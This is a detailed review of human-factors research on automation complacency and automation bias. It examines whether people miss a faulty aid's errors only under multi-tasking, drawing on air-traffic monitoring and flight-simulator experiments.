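# Whether automation-induced errors occur in single-task monitoring or only under high workload and multi-tasking

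## The question and the terms it needs

In the study of human error, automation means a machine or program that does part of a job a person would otherwise do, such as monitoring an engine gauge, picking a route, or warning a doctor about a prescription. Most of these aids are usually right, but when one is wrong, the person using it often fails to notice. Researchers in human factors, the field concerned with how people work with machines, have studied these lapses for decades, mostly in aviation and industrial plant control. Fewer studies cover medicine and, more recently, advice from AI systems.

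Researchers disagree about when the lapses happen. One view is that they happen only when a person has other tasks to do. On this view, a pilot who is steering by hand and managing fuel looks away from the gauges that the automation is monitoring, and misses a failure that the same pilot would catch if watching the gauges were the only task. In 1989, Thackray and Touchstone found no clear sign of the problem among people who monitored simulated air traffic and did nothing else. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, found it when people had three tasks but not when they had one. The other view is that the errors also occur when a person has only one task. Lyell and Coiera (2017) reached this conclusion in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of the literature.

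The answer matters to anyone who uses one assistant on one task. Suppose a tenant, doing nothing else at the time, asks a chatbot whether a lease allows pets. If the errors require competing tasks, the tenant is fairly safe, and the laboratory findings apply much more to cockpits and control rooms than to home use. The practical advice would be to do one thing at a time. If the errors also occur in single tasks, following that advice would not prevent them, and it would help more to make the chatbot's answer easy to compare with the lease.

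### Terms for the lapse and for the mistake

*Automation complacency* is checking an automated system too little, so that the person misses its failures or notices them late. For example, a driver whose navigation aid has been right for months stops reading road signs and notices too late that the aid has lost its signal. *Automation bias* is using an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, quote an older definition in which the aid becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb. At a fork in the road, a driver with this bias follows the arrow on the screen without weighing it against the sign overhead.

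Both terms describe how a person treats the aid, and two further terms describe the mistakes that result. An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, a navigation aid gives no prompt at an exit, and the driver misses the exit despite a sign in plain view. A *commission error* is acting on the aid's wrong advice or false alert, as when the aid directs the driver to turn left into a one-way street and the driver does so despite a no-entry sign.

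Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, associate wrong advice with automation bias and missing advice with complacency, whereas Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues count both omission and commission errors as automation bias. Definitions of a commission error also vary in strictness. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) limits the term to cases where clinicians follow wrong AI advice despite having information that contradicts it. Under this definition, a driver who never saw the no-entry sign would not have made a commission error. Errors are easier to score under a looser definition, because the experimenter only has to see what the person did.

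The missed exit shows why the mistake and the lapse need separate names. The driver may have stopped looking at signs, or may have seen the sign and assumed this was not the exit because the aid gave no prompt. A passenger could not tell which. To identify complacency with any confidence, a researcher needs some record of what the person checked, such as the log of drug-reference views used in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019).

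### Measuring an automation-induced error

Drivers missed exits long before they had navigation aids. A missed exit with a silent aid on the dashboard is therefore no evidence, taken alone, that the aid had anything to do with it. To find out, one needs an *unaided baseline*, meaning performance on the same items with no automation. An *automation-induced error* is then an error that people make more often with a faulty aid than with no aid, and its size is a subtraction:

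automation-induced error = error rate when the aid is wrong − error rate on the same items with no aid

Suppose an accounts office has 50 invoices with wrong totals, and a program meant to flag wrong totals misses all 50. Clerks who work with the program let 30 of them through, or 60%. Comparable clerks with the program switched off let 20 through, or 40%. The automation-induced error is the difference, 20 percentage points. The other 40 points are mistakes that clerks make even without the program.

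Commission errors need the same comparison. If clerks reject 35% of the good invoices that the program wrongly flags, and 5% of those same invoices with no program, the difference is 30 percentage points. Subtracting the 5% is necessary because people sometimes reject good items unprompted. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, medical students sometimes left out safe medicines when there was no alert.

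A common shortcut is to compare trials on which the aid was wrong with trials on which it was right. The resulting difference is larger but less useful, because it combines the harm from wrong automation with the help from correct automation. Suppose the office has another 50 wrong totals, just as hard to spot, which the program does flag, and clerks let only 5% of them through. The gap between wrong and right automation is now 55 points (60% minus 5%), but only 20 of those points are harm. The other 35 are the help that correct flags give, which reduces the error rate from 40% to 5%.

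Some medical figures present the same difficulty. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Some of that 60-point drop was almost certainly automation-induced, but we can't calculate how much from these two figures because neither measures unaided reading.

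Skitka's NASA report *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* used the better comparison, between people with and without an automated decision aid who faced exactly the same events on the same tasks. Skitka concluded that at least the omission errors would not have occurred without the aid. People with the aid also did modestly better on the events it handled correctly, so an aid can induce errors and still be worth having. In the invented office, if the program misses one wrong total in ten, clerks who use it let through 10.5% of all wrong totals (0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 5%), compared with 40% without it.

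Few of the studies that Lyell and Coiera reviewed reported whether errors with the automated aid differed significantly from errors in a control condition.

The baseline also has to come from the same condition, because busy people make more mistakes with or without an aid. In a *single-task condition*, the person only oversees or uses the automated function. In a *multi-task condition*, the person does so while carrying out other tasks. If the clerks also have to answer phones, their misses might rise from 60% to 75% with the faulty program and from 40% to 55% without it. The phones add 15 points of error in both cases, and the automation-induced part is still 20 points. To show that automation-induced errors require competing tasks, an experimenter has to find that the difference between error rates with and without the aid is about zero in the single-task condition and clear in the multi-task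 condition. To show that they don't, an experimenter only has to find a real difference in the single-task condition, even if it grows when people are busy.

A difference near zero can result from a *ceiling effect*, in which scores are so close to perfect that a real difference between conditions cannot show. Suppose the wrong totals are glaring, and clerks with nothing else to do catch 99% of them unaided and 98% with the faulty program. The clerks may still have spent half as long on each invoice when using the program, and that was enough time to catch such obvious errors. When they also have to answer the phones, time runs short, and they catch 80% unaided and 55% with the program. An experimenter could easily conclude that the phones made the clerks complacent, when they had cut back their checking with or without the phones and it had barely affected detection when they had time to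 spare. Harder items would reveal the difference, and so would a direct measure of checking, such as time per invoice. Ceiling effects are a concern for the 1993 flight-simulator comparison, where Parasuraman and colleagues described detection as "very efficient" when monitoring was the only task.

Poor performance without automation also limits how much a faulty program can increase misses. If clerks miss 95% of some very subtle errors unaided, the program can raise their miss rate by at most 5 percentage points.

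### Number of tasks, workload, time on watch and verification complexity

"Busy" can mean several things, which tend to increase together in real jobs. For example, a hospital technician might oversee software that monitors freezers and raises an alarm when one gets too warm.

The *number of tasks* is a count of the technician's separate duties. It can rise from one to two while the load stays the same. For example, the technician could watch twenty freezers for one hour, and in another hour watch ten while answering just enough phone calls to make the two hours equally demanding.

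*Workload* is the mental demand on a person, and it can be high even with one task. If the technician has to monitor sixty freezers instead of twenty while the phone stays unplugged, there is still only one task, but it is now demanding.

Time on watch can increase while the display stays the same, as when someone monitors the same twenty freezers in the first ten minutes and in the third hour. People detect fewer rare signals as a watch goes on, which psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*. It also affects people who monitor without automation, so the unaided baseline has to come from the same point in the watch.

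*Verification complexity* is how much information and reasoning it takes to check whether the aid is right. *Bias through Verifiability* (Hondrich and Ruschemeier, 2023) uses Lyell and Coiera's definition, which is based on the number of steps involved in acquiring, transforming, interpreting and using information. Checking a thermometer on the freezer door takes one glance. If the technician must instead open a log, convert the units and look up the safe limit for whatever is inside, each check takes several steps. If the readings also arrive more slowly, so that the hour as a whole is no more demanding, only verification complexity has changed.

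Workload and verification complexity are the hardest of these to separate, because checking an aid's output adds to the workload of those who do it. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* cites an earlier analysis that used the same prescribing experiment to test whether high cognitive load was causing the errors. The students who made omission errors experienced significantly *lower* load than those who made none. The most likely explanation is that they checked less, although a correlation cannot establish this. Whatever the explanation, people who experience low load are not necessarily less likely to miss an aid's mistakes.

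Keeping these conditions separate may also help reconcile the two sides. Lyell and colleagues suggest that verification complexity adds up across simultaneous tasks. If so, a second task causes errors by giving the person more to check, and a single task with enough to check could also cause them.

### The 2010 review's claim

The best-known general statement of the multi-task view is in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They write that complacency "occurs under conditions of multiple-task load", that is, when the operator has to divide attention between the automated task and other work done by hand. They add that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not eliminate it.

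The phrase "multiple-task load" conflates the number of tasks with the workload. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019), a later paper on a questionnaire for measuring people's tendency to complacency, does the same when it calls workload a key factor and then explains it by the demands of other manual tasks. It also makes the weaker claim that complacency is "less likely" under single-task conditions. This allows for some complacency in a person with one task, which a strict reading of the 2010 wording rules out.

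Parasuraman and Manzey do not put the same limit on automation bias. They report that it leads to both omission and commission errors when decision aids are imperfect, that it occurs in novices and experts, in individuals and teams, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. They do not name competing tasks as a condition. They do argue that automation bias depends on attentional processes similar to those behind complacency, and a reader could infer that it too should fade when attention is free. But Hondrich and Ruschemeier note that studies in single-task settings still reported automation bias. They say these studies also point to social and motivational causes, in that people may credit the machine with superior analytic powers or feel less than fully responsible for the decision. Neither cause depends on a high workload.

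In 2017 Lyell and Coiera described the prevailing view in human factors as that automation *bias* occurs only in multitasking environments. This is a broader claim than the one about complacency, partly because they use "automation bias" to cover studies of complacency too. The distinction matters for the tenant with the lease because the chatbot gives advice and the tenant decides whether to take it. That is a setting for automation bias, while the 2010 claim about multiple-task load concerns complacency.

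## Thackray and Touchstone's air traffic monitoring experiment

The idea that complacency depends on competing tasks comes in large part from an experiment that looked for complacency in people with only one task and found little of it. In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was planning software that would warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions and suggest ways to avoid them. Controllers would spend less time directing traffic and more time monitoring, and the FAA's medical research institute in Oklahoma City wanted to know how well they would monitor.

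### The 1982 study of controllers

In *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982), Thackray and Touchstone made a first attempt to produce complacency in the laboratory. Sixteen experienced controllers, all FAA academy instructors, each spent two hours monitoring a simulated radar screen showing 16 aircraft. They pressed a button whenever an altitude went above 55,000 feet or below 15,000. Eight of them then corrected the altitude themselves with a light pen. The other eight waited for the computer to correct it and had to step in only if it had not done so by the time a red light went out. The experimenters expected this backup role to make people less attentive and therefore slower to notice the altitude changes.

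The backup group was somewhat slower, but the difference was not significant, and with eight people in each group only a large difference would have reached significance. The number of misses was also uninformative because of a ceiling effect. One controller in each group missed one event out of 40, and the other 14 missed none. The computer never failed, so automation-induced errors could not occur, and the study could test only whether being a backup dulls attention.

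Thackray and Touchstone offered two explanations for the lack of a difference. The first is that even the controllers who made their own corrections had such a passive job that it may not be possible to make it more passive. The second is that the backup role did make controllers complacent, but their training and experience let them keep up their attention anyway. Controllers noticed changes faster than a comparison group of 16 students and missed fewer, but they slowed down in the last half-hour about as much as the students did.

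### The design of the 1989 experiment

The next study, Thackray and Touchstone's *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), addressed both explanations. The participants were 40 students with no air traffic training, half of whom had an aid that did some of the detecting and occasionally failed.

The screen showed two flight paths that did not cross, with eight aircraft on each. A block of text beside each aircraft gave its identity, altitude and speed. Over two hours, 36 events occurred, one every 200 seconds on average, and each stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. If the participant did not respond in that time, the display went back to normal and the experimenters counted a miss.

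In 12 of the events, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, supposedly because of a faulty transponder, and anyone who looked at the block would see them. In the other 24, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. These pairs were much harder to find because neither block looked wrong on its own. The participant had to compare altitudes along the path, and eight aircraft make 28 possible pairs. After finding a pair, the participant judged whether the two aircraft were flying towards each other. If they were, the participant checked that a new altitude proposed by the computer caused no new conflict, then gave it to one of them.

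For the 20 participants in the aided group, a message in the corner of the screen announced 22 of the 24 same-altitude pairs. The aid missed one pair during the first half-hour and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes, and in both cases the aircraft were flying towards each other. The other 20 participants watched the same traffic without the aid, as a baseline. The experimenters used a different set of missed pairs for each half of the aided group, so that an oddity in a single event would not decide the result.

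The experimenters told the aided group that the aid would probably miss a few pairs and that catching these was an important part of the job. They still predicted that participants would come to depend on the aid and search less, and so would miss more of the unannounced pairs than the unaided group, or find them later. They expected this gap to widen towards the end of the session.

### How many failures people caught

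The aid missed two events for each of the 20 people in the aided group, who caught 35 of these 40 events (87.5%). The unaided group caught 36 of the same 40 (90%). The automation-induced error is 2.5 percentage points, or one detection. All the misses came in the last half-hour.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Early failure: people who caught it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Early failure: mean time to notice | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
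| Late failure: people who caught it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Late failure: mean time to notice | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |

Thackray and Touchstone concluded that detection rates were essentially the same. That is a fair description of the sample, but the data are also compatible with a sizable difference among people in general. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from a miss rate 11 percentage points lower with the aid to one 16 points higher.

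Even this overstates the experiment's evidence, because it treats the early and late failures as equally informative. Everyone in both groups caught the early failure, so the only evidence of a difference in misses comes from the late one, where 5 of 20 people missed the pair with the aid and 4 of 20 missed it without. The interval for the difference in miss rates runs from about 21 points lower with the aid to about 31 points higher. The aid may have made no difference, or it may have raised the miss rate from 20% to around 50%. The 20-point effect in the invented accounts office is well within that interval.

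The experiment could clearly detect an automation-induced error only if more than half of the aided group missed the late failure. With 4 misses in the unaided group, at least 11 of the 20 aided participants would have had to miss it for the difference to be significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts.

The best single estimate of the difference is still small, and the almost identical results are some evidence against the prediction that detection would be worse. But the multi-task view requires the difference to be about zero in a single-task condition, and a study with 20 people per group and one informative event per person cannot establish that.

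The aid also made detection faster overall. When it announced a pair, participants found the two aircraft in 6.6 seconds on average. Unaided participants took 19.8 seconds in the first hour and 30.4 in the second. Even counting the two failures, the aided group needed about 8 seconds per detected pair, compared with about 25 for the unaided group.

### The slower response to the early failure

Participants with the aid took twice as long on average to notice the early failure, 28.2 seconds against 14.1. The difference was statistically significant, even though participants had no manual task to distract them. Times in the aided group also varied far more, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds against 7. The higher average reflects some participants who took very much longer, rather than a uniform delay of 14 seconds. Because of this skew, the experimenters used a test based on the ranking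 of the times, which a few extreme values cannot dominate.

Whether the delay is an automation-induced error depends on what counts as an error. Everyone found the pair within the 90-second limit, so nobody made an error by the experiment's scoring. Had the experimenters chosen a limit of 30 seconds, some of the slow responses would have been misses, and more of those would probably have been in the aided group. The delay is easier to call a sign of complacency, which, according to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, researchers often measure as either a failure to detect an error or an unacceptably slow response.

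Thackray and Touchstone (1988), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, used a version of the same simulation in which every aircraft flew at 450 knots. Two aircraft flying head-on at that speed get one nautical mile closer every four seconds, so a 14-second delay brings them about 3.5 nautical miles closer, which a controller would not consider trivial.

In their 1989 discussion, Thackray and Touchstone report no evidence of reduced "detection efficiency", but in the introduction they define the term as detection times and miss rates together. By that definition, efficiency did fall at the early failure. The result still went against their hypothesis, because they had expected the gap to be larger at the end of the session.

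The delay has several possible causes, which cannot be distinguished from button presses alone. Participants with the aid may have compared altitudes less often because the aid was doing it, or they may have seen the matching altitudes but hesitated because no message had appeared. They may also have lacked practice. The session had contained two to five other same-altitude pairs before the early failure, and the aid had pointed these out to them, while the unaided group had searched for the pairs themselves after instructions that stressed constant comparison of altitudes. In each case the aid caused the delay, but only reduced checking is complacency in the strict sense. Long experience of a reliable aid cannot explain the delay, because the aid had announced at most five pairs in the session by then.

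The two groups noticed the Xs equally quickly, and nobody missed any, which the experimenters took as a sign that scanning stayed roughly constant. This leaves open whether the aided group compared altitudes less, because a person can spot Xs by scanning the screen without comparing any altitudes. In the 1988 experiment, Thackray and Touchstone filmed the faces of 48 students who did the task without the conflict-detecting aid. For 40 of the missed same-altitude pairs, the film covered the whole 90 seconds, and in 39 of those cases the student's eyes were open and scanning the display throughout. Evidently people can scan the display and still not make the comparison.

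By the end of the session the gap between the groups had shrunk to 2.1 seconds and was no longer significant. Most of the change came from the unaided group, which slowed from 14.1 to 23.9 seconds, probably because of the vigilance decrement, although the early and late pairs may also have differed in difficulty. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) states that participants responded faster to the second failure. The aided group did so on average, but only by about two seconds, from 28.2 to 26.0. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that participants overcame their reliance on the aid.

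The late averages must also exclude the people who missed the event. If the experimenters had counted each of the five misses in the aided group as 90 seconds, the other 15 people would have needed to average under 5 seconds, which is faster than people responded to announced pairs. The late comparison therefore omits the slowest participants in both groups. For the remaining 31 people, a rough interval for the difference runs from 10 seconds faster with the aid to 14 seconds slower. A delay as large as the early one is at the edge of that range.

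### Motivation and the length of the session

Thackray and Touchstone's main explanation for the similar detection rates was motivation. In their experience, students took these simulations seriously and often seemed to see themselves as controllers. Students in the aided group also knew that backing up the aid was an important part of the job. These students may therefore have tried hard enough to make up for any tendency to rely on the aid.

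Thackray and Touchstone support this with the participants' ratings. On a nine-point scale, boredom rose from 3.2 to 6.3 over the session with the aid and from 3.1 to 5.9 without it. Tiredness rose and attentiveness fell in both groups, and none of the differences between groups was significant. Afterward, both groups said the task was moderately difficult and took an average amount of effort. The similar tiredness also counts against the idea that the aid masked the harm from relying on it by keeping people fresher.

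These ratings are weak evidence about checking, though. Participants reported no change in difficulty or effort between the start and end of the two-hour session, even though unaided participants became about 50% slower at finding same-altitude pairs. If people did not notice a slowdown that large, they might also not have noticed that they were comparing fewer altitudes because of the aid.

The motivation explanation is still plausible, and it limits how far the result applies. These participants knew the aid would fail, and it failed on 2 of 24 pairs, or about 8%. Everyone in the aided group also caught the early failure, so for the remaining hour and a half they knew from experience that the aid could miss a conflict. Someone whose aid has worked for months, without a recent failure or a pointed warning, may behave differently. The experimenters made a similar point about future air traffic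 systems, whose failure rates they expected to be extremely low.

Thackray and Touchstone also cautioned that their results applied to relatively short periods of monitoring. According to Prinzel, Parasuraman and colleagues likewise gave the short session as one reason the 1989 study found no complacency. This explanation is hard to accept if "short" means two hours, because poor monitoring appeared after about 20 minutes in Parasuraman and colleagues' own experiment on the role of competing tasks. It is more plausible if complacency depends on using the same aid for weeks or months, which neither experiment tested.

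### The missing second task

The other reason that Prinzel attributes to Parasuraman and colleagues, and the one that shaped later research, is that participants had a single monitoring task. In pilots' incident reports, complacency was most likely when the pilot had many functions to perform besides monitoring the automation.

By 1997 this had become the standard interpretation, though it was based on the later flight-simulator work. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a report on human factors in air traffic control, describes people as very efficient at detecting any failures in automation when monitoring is their only task. It attributes complacency to relying too much on automation when task load is high. The 1989 figures fit poorly with the first claim, because monitoring was inefficient by the time of the late failure, with or without automation. A quarter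 of the aided group missed that failure, as did a fifth of the unaided group.

Incident reports are also weak evidence for the competing-task account. Pilots nearly always have several things to do, so most reports of complacency would come from busy pilots even if workload made no difference. To judge the effect of other tasks, one would need to know how often pilots miss failures when they are only monitoring.

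There is reason to doubt that the 1989 task was too simple to produce complacency. Thackray and Touchstone describe it as having a "high visual taskload", and their earlier results support that description. Their 1988 report cites an earlier experiment that compared 8 aircraft with 16. Misses of same-altitude pairs increased significantly during the watch only with 16. The rate at which a flickering light appears steady, which falls with fatigue, also dropped significantly only with 16. In the 1988 experiment itself, which used 16 aircraft, students missed 4% of the pairs in the first hour and 13% in the second. The 1989 task was monotonous and lacked a manual task such as steering, but finding an unannounced pair was demanding work. Like the job of the technician with sixty freezers and no phone, it combined a high workload with a single task.

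Verification complexity was fairly high too. To check that the aid had missed nothing, a participant had to compare altitudes along both paths repeatedly as aircraft came and went. The 1982 controllers only had to compare each altitude with two fixed limits, and they missed almost nothing. Thackray and Touchstone compared three of their experiments and found that when events took more processing to detect, participants found them more slowly and their performance declined more steeply over the watch. They made this comparison after the fact, across separate studies of people working without a conflict-detecting aid. It therefore explains why the pairs were hard to spot, but doesn't show whether an aid makes people check them less.

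It is unclear whether the 1989 study was strictly single-task. The aid covered only same-altitude pairs. Participants also had to watch for the Xs without help, correct them, resolve conflicts, and remember which harmless pairs they had already dealt with. All this can reasonably be treated as a single job of monitoring traffic on one screen, and the experimenters never presented two events at once, but looking for Xs can take attention from comparing altitudes. Neither reading gives much support to the view that complacency needs competing tasks. If the Xs count as a second task, the similar detection rates come from a mild multi-task condition, and we can learn little from them about people with only one task. If the Xs do not count, the slow response to the early failure occurred in a single-task condition, which is some evidence against that view.

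The experiment can't separate these explanations because it varied only the presence of the aid. Everyone in the aided group received the same warning, watched for the same two hours and had no manual task. The strong warning, the frequent failures or the lack of a competing task could each have kept detection up, and a sample this small could have hidden a real effect. Isolating the effect of a competing task would require running the same monitoring job with and without other work.

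## The 1993 flight-simulator comparison of one task with three

In experiments published in 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues came close to directly comparing single-task with multi-task monitoring. People watched the same automated gauges either as their only task or alongside two manual tasks. Those with only the gauges caught nearly every automation failure, while some of those with three tasks caught only about a third. This result is the main experimental support for the view that complacency occurs only when people have competing tasks.

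### The task battery

The experiments used the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a set of simplified cockpit tasks that run simultaneously in separate windows on one screen. *The Multi-Attribute Task Battery for Human Operator Workload and Strategic Behavior Research* (Comstock and Arnegard, 1992) describes the original NASA version, in which people track a target, monitor gauges, manage fuel and handle radio communications. The 1993 experiments left out the radio task. Parasuraman, Bahri and Molloy had revised the software so that an experimenter could automate any one task and leave the others manual (*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 1992).

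In the tracking task, the person uses a joystick to hold a drifting circle in the center of a window. In the fuel task, the person keeps two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while flow rates change and a pump occasionally stops for a minute. Both tasks were always manual. The third task was to watch four gauges showing engine temperature and pressure. Each pointer normally wavers around the middle of its scale, and a malfunction shifts it away from the middle.

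A computer routine handled most of the malfunctions. When it worked, a red light came on and the routine corrected the malfunction within four seconds. When it failed, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the malfunction to press the key for that gauge. If they didn't, the malfunction cleared by itself and counted as a miss. Verification complexity was low because checking the routine required only looking at four pointers, with no memory or arithmetic.

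### Two experiments

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a companion report with the same main title, first described the three-task experiment. Twenty-four non-pilots completed four 30-minute sessions, with 16 malfunctions every ten minutes. For six people, the routine always caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions (87.5%), and for another six it always caught 9 (56.25%). For the other 12, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

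The main hypothesis was about the consistency of the aid's performance and had little to do with the number of tasks. It came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form an impression of something when they have no reason to think hard about it, and later fail to reconsider it. The experimenters expected an aid that always performed equally well to encourage such a fixed impression, and an aid whose performance kept changing to prevent it.

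Before the automated sessions, participants practiced all three tasks manually for ten minutes, with instructions to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges would be automated, but warned that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

In the second 1993 experiment, 16 people had the automated gauges and no other task.

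### The size of the error with three tasks

Parasuraman and colleagues found that people doing three tasks caught 33% of the automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. When people watched the gauges manually while doing the other two tasks, they caught over 70% of malfunctions. This rate is an unaided baseline for estimating automation-induced error.

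| Condition | Caught by the person | Missed | Automation-induced error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks, gauges manual | over 70% | under 30% | (baseline) |
| Three tasks, constant reliability | 33% | 67% | more than 37 points |
| Three tasks, varying reliability | 82% | 18% | none apparent |
| Gauges only, automated | nearly 100% | almost none | almost none |

The very large error, of more than 37 points, appeared only when the automation's reliability was constant. The group whose automation varied in reliability had the same gauges, the same manual tasks and the same instruction to focus on them. Competing tasks are therefore not enough to cause the error, even if they are necessary for it. The difference between the groups was not significant in the first ten minutes, but it was in every ten-minute block after that.

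The baseline is imperfect. The 1992 report mentions similar, high detection rates in both groups under manual control, apparently during the practice period. If the figure of over 70% comes from there, it was measured before the long automated sessions and under an instruction to treat all three tasks equally. Some of the 37 points could then reflect tiredness or following the later instruction. Tiredness alone is an unlikely explanation, because the group with varying reliability did well throughout the two hours. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) also found that people detected fewer failures than under manual control, even when the automation had low reliability.

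Despite the misses, the more reliable routine still improved overall detection. It left people two of the 16 malfunctions in every ten minutes. If they caught 33% of those two, person and routine together caught about 14.7 of the 16, or 92%, well above the manual figure. The less reliable routine left seven malfunctions, and at the same 33% the combined total would be about 71%, no clear improvement on having no automation.

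Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups with constantly high and constantly low reliability. This is surprising, because the low-reliability routine missed seven malfunctions every ten minutes, which gave people good reason to watch it. But each group had only six people, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

### What a score near 100% can show

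Participants who monitored only the gauges caught nearly 100% of the failures, in about 2.5 seconds on average, whether the automated routine's reliability was constant or varied. Either the effect was absent or the task was too easy to reveal it. Which explanation is right depends on which effect is meant.

When people had the aid and no task other than monitoring these gauges, they missed almost nothing, so the aid caused almost no misses, regardless of how an unaided group would have scored.

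Complacency is harder to rule out, because people can check the gauges much less often and still catch nearly every failure. Each failure lasts ten seconds. Suppose someone looks at the gauges at random moments, once every 1.5 seconds on average, and needs one second to respond. They would respond in 2.5 seconds on average and miss fewer than 1% of failures. If they looked half as often, they would still catch about 95%, and their average response time would rise to about 3.5 seconds.

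Response time is a more sensitive measure, but only if it is compared with that of people watching the same gauges without automation. Even if response times don't differ between constant and varying reliability, both kinds of automation could still be slowing people down. In Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 study, everyone caught the early failure, but the people with the aid took longer to notice it.

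Even so, a 2.5-second response can't include a long lapse in attention. If unaided people had needed 1.5 seconds, the aid would have delayed the response by one second, compared with 14 seconds in the 1989 study. So people with nothing else to do most likely did keep a close watch on these gauges.

It is much less clear that they would do the same in a harder single task. The 1989 participants had to compare many pairs of numbers to find two aircraft at the same altitude, whereas a shifted pointer is visible at a glance. The gauges-only condition combined a single task with a light workload and very easy checks, and adding the manual tasks increased both the workload and the number of tasks. Participants with all three tasks were also told to focus on something other than the gauges, an instruction that would make no sense with gauges alone. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect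 of the number of tasks from the effect of workload, which would require testing a demanding single task.

Extra tasks also make people worse at watching gauges when nothing is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues had eight people do the three tasks manually, one at a time, in pairs and all together. Performance on each task fell when a second task was added and again when a third was added, and monitoring was among the tasks most affected. So part of the drop from nearly 100% to 33%, perhaps close to 30 points, comes from having to steer and manage fuel while watching gauges, rather than from automation.

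### The attention account

The usual explanation for the 1993 results is that people have limited attention and move it from the automated task to the manual ones. The tracking circle drifts off as soon as a person stops steering, whereas the automation usually handles the gauges without help. When the gauges are the only task, people have nowhere else to move their attention, so they keep watching.

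Under the same simple model of random looks, a person would have to look at the gauges about once every 7.5 seconds to catch 70% of malfunctions, and about once every 22 seconds to catch 33%. These figures only illustrate how large the shift might be, and they assume that anyone who looks at a shifted pointer notices it.

Competition for attention can explain why people with three tasks missed more failures than people with one. It doesn't explain why varying the aid's reliability made such a difference, since the constant- and varying-reliability groups had the same manual tasks. Explaining that requires the further assumption that people decide how much to check the aid partly from how it has behaved. Some researchers argue that checking less is sensible in these circumstances, and others object that even two failures every ten minutes is far more than real automation produces.

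There is little evidence that people did the manual tasks better when they monitored the gauges poorly, although such an improvement might be expected if they were shifting attention to those tasks. Singh (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, found no sign of a trade-off between the tasks, although people using automation of constant reliability monitored the gauges poorly. The 1992 report likewise found no significant difference in tracking. Perhaps the extra attention improved tracking too little to detect in such small groups, or perhaps people gave less attention to the gauges without giving more to anything else. The second possibility would weaken the multi-task view, because a person with one task can also let attention lapse.

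### Moving the gauges

In the original layout, the gauges were at the edge of the display and the manual tasks were in the center. People might have missed failures only because they were looking elsewhere, in which case a better layout would solve the problem.

In Singh's 1997 experiment, the gauges were in the center. Twelve nonpilots did the usual three tasks over two days, six with a constant automation reliability of 87.5% and six with varying reliability. The constant-reliability group still monitored poorly, but the varying-reliability group did not. This shows that a central position doesn't prevent the problem. It is weaker evidence that position makes no difference, because a moderate improvement over the old layout would be hard to detect with six people per group.

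Duley, Westerman, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) superimposed the gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone steering also had the gauges in view. Monitoring of the automation remained poor. If people can miss a shifted pointer that is right in front of them, the problem is at least partly what they attend to, not only where they look. The films from Thackray and Touchstone's 1988 experiment also suggest this, since they show students missing matching altitudes while scanning the screen.

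Eye movements are therefore useful but incomplete evidence, since they can show that a person never checked the gauges but can't confirm that a person who looked was checking them. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, studied both where people looked and how many failures they caught. They found that monitoring was worse when people had no explanation of the aid's behavior. Knowing when an aid is likely to fail can thus help people monitor it better, even though it doesn't reduce their other work.

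### Varying the workload

If competition for attention causes the misses, they should become more frequent when the other work is heavier and less frequent when it is lighter. Several experiments varied the workload while people continued to do more than one task.

Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 people monitor several automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Each person worked under both high and low workload and caught fewer automation failures when the workload was high. People also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. The sample is four times as large as that of the 1993 three-task experiment, so the effect of workload on detection is fairly secure. But a heavier workload would probably lower detection without automation too, so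 we can't infer from this drop whether automation-induced errors increased.

Reducing the load can help people who monitor without automation. In another experiment in the 1992 report, automating the tracking or the fuel task helped people respond faster to gauges they monitored manually. Automating tracking also made monitoring more accurate at first, but this advantage faded with practice. The tasks therefore competed partly because people were inexperienced. This fits the attention account, since a practiced task needs less attention.

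Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, describes US Navy research in which making a tracking task more demanding improved performance on a classification task that people were doing at the same time. Tracking performance did not change significantly, and the researchers suspected that people had switched to a different way of steering. Morrison and colleagues concluded that a multi-task environment is best seen as one complex task, with people distributing their effort strategically among its parts.

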